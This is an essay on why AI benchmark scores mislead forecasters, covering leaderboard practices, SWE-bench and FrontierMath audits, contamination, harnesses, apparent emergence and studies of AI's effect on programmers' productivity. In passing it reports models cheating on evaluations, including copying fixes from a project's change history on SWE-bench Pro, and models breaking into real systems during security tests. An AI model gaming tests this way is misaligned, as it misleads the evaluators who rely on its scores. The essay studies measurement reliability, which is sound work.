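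The best-documented case is LMArena, which rates models by people's votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that LMArena had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed how much companies gained from this practice.

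Meta placed one version of Llama 4 near the top of the leaderboard but released a different version, which ranked far lower. Branford and Kraft recount that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A forecaster who combined those scores would be crediting one model with the results of several.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of data from LMArena. With the most data, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, did not improve. This is good evidence that a developer can double a model's score on one kind of test by preparing for it, while gaining little on other tests.

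Models sometimes cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, some models copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### SWE-bench, wrong in both directions

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The fix must pass all of a set of tests that the model can't see. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

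Many of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers for each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later judged the error rate in this set "relatively low".

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test had reached a limit, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults that made them extremely hard or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

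The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

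These faults make scores too low. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the audit had classed as almost impossible. The fix for one of them had to include a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had introduced this setting in about version 4.1, and decided to add it.

To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw out what each model remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. This proves the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from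 it.

A rough calculation shows that, with both errors present, the published scores are consistent with either rapid progress or none. About 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the two best scores of 74.9% and 80.9% would mean that models solved 90% and 97% of the other 418 problems. The failure rate on those problems would have fallen by about two-thirds in six months, which is rapid progress hidden by the ceiling. But if the later model had also solved 31 faulty problems from memory, as GPT-5.2 may have, it would have solved only 89% of the others, and contamination could explain the whole rise.

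The audit can't settle this because it covered only problems that o3 often failed, which made it better suited to finding tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept wrong ones. Nobody checked the other 362 problems in the same way.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents that could run the code checked the tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise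 in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

This audit found some faults that can lower scores and others that can raise them. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. That leaves 23% to 25% of tasks with faults that should make a correct fix fail. If these tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above about 77%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some of them by guessing well, remembering the original fix or copying it.

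The 57-point rise is too large for these faults to explain, so AI clearly became better at such tasks. But scores near 80% are now weak evidence of which model is better or whether progress is slowing.

### A third of the problems, then 42%

Questions that experts write specially for a test can also contain many errors. FrontierMath's problems are original, and mathematicians checked them before Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the flags, the share with errors came to 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

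If all these errors had made the official answers wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original version. A forecaster who saw scores level off there might have concluded that AI had reached its limit in mathematics.

Correcting the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, could change a model's score substantially. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the original version, or 38%. The review corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all 19 of these but could solve the 12 corrected ones, its score would rise to 30 out of 41, or 73%, without any improvement in its mathematical ability.

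That is an upper limit, but the real effect was probably large, judging by the next model's scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of the corrected Tier 4. On the easier tiers, before the correction, it had been less than two points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, at 51.7% against 50.0% in OpenAI's figures. So most of the apparent leap from 38% to 75% probably came from the corrections, though differences in how the models were run may also have contributed. The corrections also partly explain the rise on Tier 4 from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, because the two scores come from different versions of the test.

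The models' ranking seems to have changed much less than their scores. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary of the update by the marketing company Digital Applied, describes higher scores for all models and broadly the same ranking. We would expect this if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score about equally.

### Harnesses and budgets

A model can also fail a sound question because of how testers run it. Pimpale and colleagues noted that a better harness nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on the harness. Trivial technical problems can also lower a score. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how requests to GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out, so staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model scored 31%, well above the previous record of 19%. Counting the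 timeouts as wrong answers would have hidden much of that advance.

Limits on computing can also make a score lower than the real ability. On FrontierMath, a model has to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the run ends at a million. A model that would have found the answer at two million tokens gets the same zero as one that would never have found it. If newer models gain more from long reasoning, a fixed limit underestimates their ability by a growing amount, and the measured trend is flatter than the real one.

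Some testers limit how much money a model can spend on each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each of five AI models $300 per problem to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in a form that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). A fixed budget treats models tested at the same time equally, but $300 will buy more computing as prices fall, so the trend in scores will reflect both better models and lower prices. That trend is more useful for forecasting what customers will be able to afford than for forecasting ability.

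### Why steady progress can look sudden

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small language models seemed to lack and larger ones had, with little sign of gradual improvement in between. They called these abilities emergent. If abilities really appear this way, extending the trend from smaller models would not predict them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo traced many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

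| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The model improves by ten points at each step, but its score stays near zero for the first half of the table and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 sums, a tester would probably see no right answers until the model was getting about 60% of the digits right.

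Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the jump became a smooth rise. When they used many more questions, even the weaker models were right slightly more often than by chance. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, occurred under just two ways of scoring, one of which required the answer to match exactly.

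Forecasters can therefore track the share of correct digits and calculate when whole answers will start to come out right. But partial credit doesn't remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted the next word in ordinary text. On several tests, including MMLU and school arithmetic, models did no better than guessing until this skill passed a certain level, and then improved. The threshold remained even when scoring gave partial credit. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so the need to get many steps right in a row can't easily explain the result.

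A jump in scores that comes from the scoring method can still matter in practice. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a bug fix that breaks the rest of the program. Here an all-or-nothing score is closer to what users care about, and partial credit is mainly useful as an early warning. Neither SWE-bench nor FrontierMath gives partial credit, so a score near zero on a new test of this kind is weak evidence that models are far from succeeding.

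### Scores that go out of date

A score can be accurate when published but predict the same model's later performance poorly. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 freely available models on 12 datasets of dated questions, such as questions about news articles or scientific papers. It then checked how well each model's score on one year's questions predicted its score on a later year's questions.

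The error grew as the gap between the years widened, and very large errors became especially common. Only the material changes in this comparison, not the model. On LiveCodeBench, a test made of recent programming problems, the error in predicting a model's score on next month's problems more than doubled when the available results were 12 months old instead of one month old.

Benchmarks usually average over questions of all ages, which hides this. Predicting the next year's score from the latest year alone, instead of from the average of all earlier years, reduced the error by about a third. When Thomas and colleagues chose between models using methods that took dates into account, they picked one more than two points worse than the best about half as often as with methods that didn't.

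The errors don't always go in the same direction, so a forecaster can't correct old scores by subtracting a few points. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on later questions about the news, but worse at predicting the citations in later scientific papers. Contamination could explain part of the general pattern, since older questions have had more time to get into training data. But text also changes over time. Thomas and colleagues trained small models on web pages from single years and found that they predicted text from nearby years best. The models did worse on text from after their training year than on text from before it, and a model in use always has to process later text.

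### Is it a test of the right thing?

All these errors are differences between a score and an ability, so a tester needs to say which ability the test is meant to measure. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only about half came with any evidence that they measure what they claim to (construct validity). Just 16% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models. Branford and Kraft note that more than half relied on a disputed definition of the ability or gave none.

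In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed no better with one another than with benchmarks of a different capability. In some cases, two benchmarks agreed more closely when they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than when they were meant to measure the same capability. One well-known test of social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

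If format affects scores this much, a developer who makes a model better at multiple-choice questions could raise its scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. This would look like a broad gain in ability, and combining the benchmarks into an index wouldn't remove the error.

### Which repairs work?

Keeping questions private is the usual defence against contamination, and FrontierMath allows a partial check on whether it works. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to most of its problems. Branford and Kraft object that only a verbal agreement kept OpenAI from training on them. But Epoch AI withheld some solutions. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, so there is no evidence here that OpenAI's access raised the score,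 though there are too few problems to rule out a modest effect.

Keeping questions private makes other errors harder to find. Outsiders could not check most of FrontierMath's problems, and its errors lasted 19 months. Private questions therefore need an auditor who can see them.

Audits have the best record of the repairs so far. They found faults that earlier expert reviews had missed in all three benchmarks, and they are becoming cheaper as AI models become able to do much of the checking. On SWE-bench Pro, the agents were slightly more cautious than the engineers about calling a task broken, but they found the same main kinds of fault. An audit should also include questions that models get right, since it will otherwise miss tests that accept wrong answers. Testers also have to rerun older models on the corrected questions, or the correction's effect on scores will look like progress.

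A common harness removes one source of difference between models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes testing every model with the same setup. But a shared harness can suit one model better than another, it can't fix a broken task, and it goes out of date. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes that Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so part of any rise in scores across that date may come from the upgrade. The safest series for a forecaster uses one harness for all the models and shows the best score achieved by other means separately.

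Reporting uncertainty takes almost no effort and keeps people from reading too much into small differences. When GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on Tier 4, it led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single problem, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* said in its first lines that the lead was not statistically significant. But the usual margin of error covers only chance. For a score of 80.9% on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, that margin is about 3.4 points either way, while faulty problems could have lowered the score by up to 16 points.

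## Do rising scores predict results outside the tests?

Even when a test score is accurate, a forecaster needs to know whether systems with higher scores do more useful work. Psychologists answered this question for IQ by tracking how test-takers performed in their jobs. The equivalent for AI would be to give the same jobs to many systems with different scores and compare the results. Researchers have mostly used less direct methods, either comparing people working with and without AI or asking experts whether they would accept a model's work.

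### Programmers with and without AI

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 96 Google engineers did the same programming task, some with AI tools and some without. AI reduced the time the task took by about 21%, though the margin of error was wide. A single assigned task may not resemble an engineer's usual work, so METR ran a trial on real work in early 2025.

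Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 jobs to do on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each job, a random draw determined whether they could use AI. They defined the jobs before the draw, so access to AI couldn't inflate the results by leading them to split one job into three.

Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

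Test scores at the time suggested that AI would speed the programmers up. The best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the programmers mainly used, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. But the programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had strict standards, so AI could help less. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows programmers down in general.

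In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time taken by 18% among the ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% among the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

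Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the programmer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of an experiment, the experiment will show a saving of only 14%. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much.

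Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem but relies on their judgement. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that the programmers in the first trial had mistaken a slowdown for a speed-up. That mistake makes the survey figures weak evidence of the real gain.

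### Passing the tests and passing review

Automatic tests can miss much of what makes code usable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the first trial, and 38% of its attempts passed the original programmers' tests. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation.

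METR estimated that repairing a passing attempt would take 26 minutes on average, compared with about 80 minutes for the original programmers to do such a task from scratch, so a passing attempt could still save time. But a programmer also has to write the instructions, wait for the result and read the code, even for attempts that turn out to be useless.

These were rough judgements by METR's staff, so METR later asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, to review solutions. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems and 47 human solutions that the projects had merged in the past, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR (2026) divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

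On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were 24 points lower on average than the automatic ones. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Some of these didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, because the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a solution after review. METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject any solution that failed the automatic tests, and found one exception when it checked this on 27 problems. However, OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

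A constant gap would not distort the rate of progress, so METR also checked whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing.

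### From code to finished software

Studies of whole companies and websites can include work that trials of separate tasks leave out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. The company counted pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

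The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise could have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was an increase of 46%. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate a gain that grows with use.

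The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not split their work into smaller pieces to reach their public target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but in older projects the increase was only 12% and was not statistically significant. The smaller increase in older projects fits the results of METR's first trial, in which programmers worked on large, mature projects.

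Reviewing became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI automatically reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues could not measure defects or how hard the code would be to maintain.

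Other data suggest that quality can suffer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster. Faros sells software for monitoring engineering teams, so independent researchers should check these figures before anyone relies on them.

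In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table combines their estimates for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

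| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (+180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (+30%) |

The effect shrinks at each stage. AI may write longer code, which would explain part of the huge rise in lines but not the difference between commits and releases. These totals add up separate estimates for people who adopted different tools, so they don't describe one group of developers. Developers may also adopt a tool just when they are about to become busier. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, far less than the 109% increase for agents that work alongside the developer.

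Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work needed at each stage. In their model, code and human effort replace each other poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, output is

(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

In this model, if AI doubles the amount of code while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. After a certain point, better coding AI hardly increases output unless AI also takes over reviewing, testing and release.

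More releases may not mean people use more software. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

### Did better models bring larger gains?

To learn whether higher scores lead to larger benefits, researchers need to compare the effects of stronger and weaker models, not just AI with no AI. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release in 2025. The effect on their commits levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5, which also scored much higher on tests. Developers who adopted autocomplete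 in 2022 used the same model throughout the period studied, and its effect on them did not grow.

This is the best evidence from these studies that gains on tests carry over to work, but it comes mainly from one release. He and his colleagues show the risk of relying on so few releases. They tried to estimate the effects of three Claude releases at their company, then repeated the calculation for August 2025, which they treated as a month without a release. August seemed to have as large an effect as the three releases. This check isn't perfect, because Anthropic released Opus 4.1 that month, but the company's use of AI was also rising quickly throughout the period, so their data can't separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use.

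### Research and other paid work

A model that does only part of a software job well can still be useful, but in research the hardest part may be deciding what to try and recognising a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the agents' results and rejected both.

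Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge other approaches harshly when they already have their own answer. Still, a second model with a different harness failed in the same way. METR similarly found that its staff could not use any of the evaluations that models designed.

The technology writer Ramez Naam drew a similar conclusion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) from an OpenAI chart of its models' performance on real research tasks. He read the chart as showing an 80% time horizon that stayed flat at about 15 minutes. On METR's automatically marked tasks, the 80% horizon had risen to about three hours by May 2026. A flat line would be strong evidence against relying on METR's trend if the research tasks stayed equally hard. But if OpenAI's researchers gave newer models harder tasks of the same length, the line could stay flat while the models improved.

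Two tests of other paid work gave very different results in autumn 2025. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. They judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the person's in 48% of cases when GDPval launched in September 2025. That December, they did so in 71% of cases for GPT-5.2.

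The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent at launch produced work a client would accept in 2.5% of the projects.

The projects took people about 29 hours on average, and a client may need several files that fit together, such as a drawing and a matching 3D model. Each GDPval task supplies the background material and requires one piece of work. A forecaster who used GDPval to predict results on whole projects would have been far too optimistic in 2025. GDPval may also add little to what a forecaster can learn from other tests, since Zhu found that it and similar benchmarks don't form a separate factor.

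Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on routine office tasks such as searching files and querying databases. Rankings on the usual benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and newer versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen did not always beat older ones. Most of the models were small, so the result may not apply to the leading models. Roig also works for the company that makes the test.

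Work with physical materials involves steps that no written test includes. In a 2025 laboratory trial, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI or a group that had only the internet. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. These were about four and five people, too few to rule out a useful benefit or some harm from AI. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what novices could do with current ones.

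### Computer security

In computer security, results outside the tests quickly followed rising scores. In early 2026, models' scores on security tests rose faster than the earlier trend. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security evaluations.

Several of the obstacles to using AI at work are weaker in cyberattacks. An intrusion either succeeds or fails, much as on a test, and it doesn't require a maintainer to approve the code or the target organisation to adopt anything. One success may also be enough, even at a success rate that would be unacceptable in a programmer's work. A system with a 5% chance of getting into each of 100 independent targets has a 99% chance of getting into at least one.

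These cases show that the models' abilities were not confined to test environments. But there were only a few cases, all during the companies' own evaluations, so they don't measure how closely scores predict harm. Criminals may have less computing power or weaker models, and defenders also use AI.

### Wrong measure or delayed effect?

A high score might bring little benefit at work for either of two reasons. The test may leave out steps that the job requires, so the score measures the wrong thing. Or the score may be a good measure of what the model can do, but people need time to make use of it. A forecaster can allow for that delay by expecting the benefits a few years after the scores, but this doesn't help if the model can't do the job.

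Similar delays have happened before. Firms invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only once they had also reorganised their work and trained their staff. More than 70% of developers said in a 2026 survey that they used AI every day, so software companies already have the tools. Any remaining delay at these companies is more likely to come from the time it takes to reorganise the work, for instance to find a faster way to review code.

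Experts can help tell the explanations apart by judging a model's work directly. Adoption can't explain why maintainers would turn away half of the solutions that passed the tests, or why the researchers behind two papers rejected the agents' research. In both cases, the work wasn't good enough. Better instructions or a chance to revise might have fixed some of it, but the scores overstated how much of the work people could use as it was.

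When good work is finished but has to wait for someone, the problem is a bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from first review to merging but didn't need more rounds of revision. This suggests that the delay came more from reviewers' lack of time than from bad code. Such a delay may last for years unless someone hires more reviewers or finds a safe way to automate their work.

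Researchers can also check whether the benefit grows while the model stays the same, as it should if people need time to learn to use it. With autocomplete in 2022, the increase in commits instead fell from 61% in the first ten weeks to 36% in weeks 21 to 30. However, thirty weeks is probably too short to detect the effects of reorganising a company. He and colleagues found that the gain grew from 1.5 times after three months to 2 times after nine, but new models came out during those months.

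A company could run a more decisive experiment by randomly assigning teams an older or newer model for at least a year, with enough reviewers for both groups. It would need to count the work that customers accept and use, because commits and pull requests can rise even when that work doesn't. If the newer model's advantage in accepted work grew over the year, its test scores were a fair guide to its usefulness, but the benefit was delayed. If its teams wrote more code without delivering more work that customers used, the tests were probably measuring the wrong thing.
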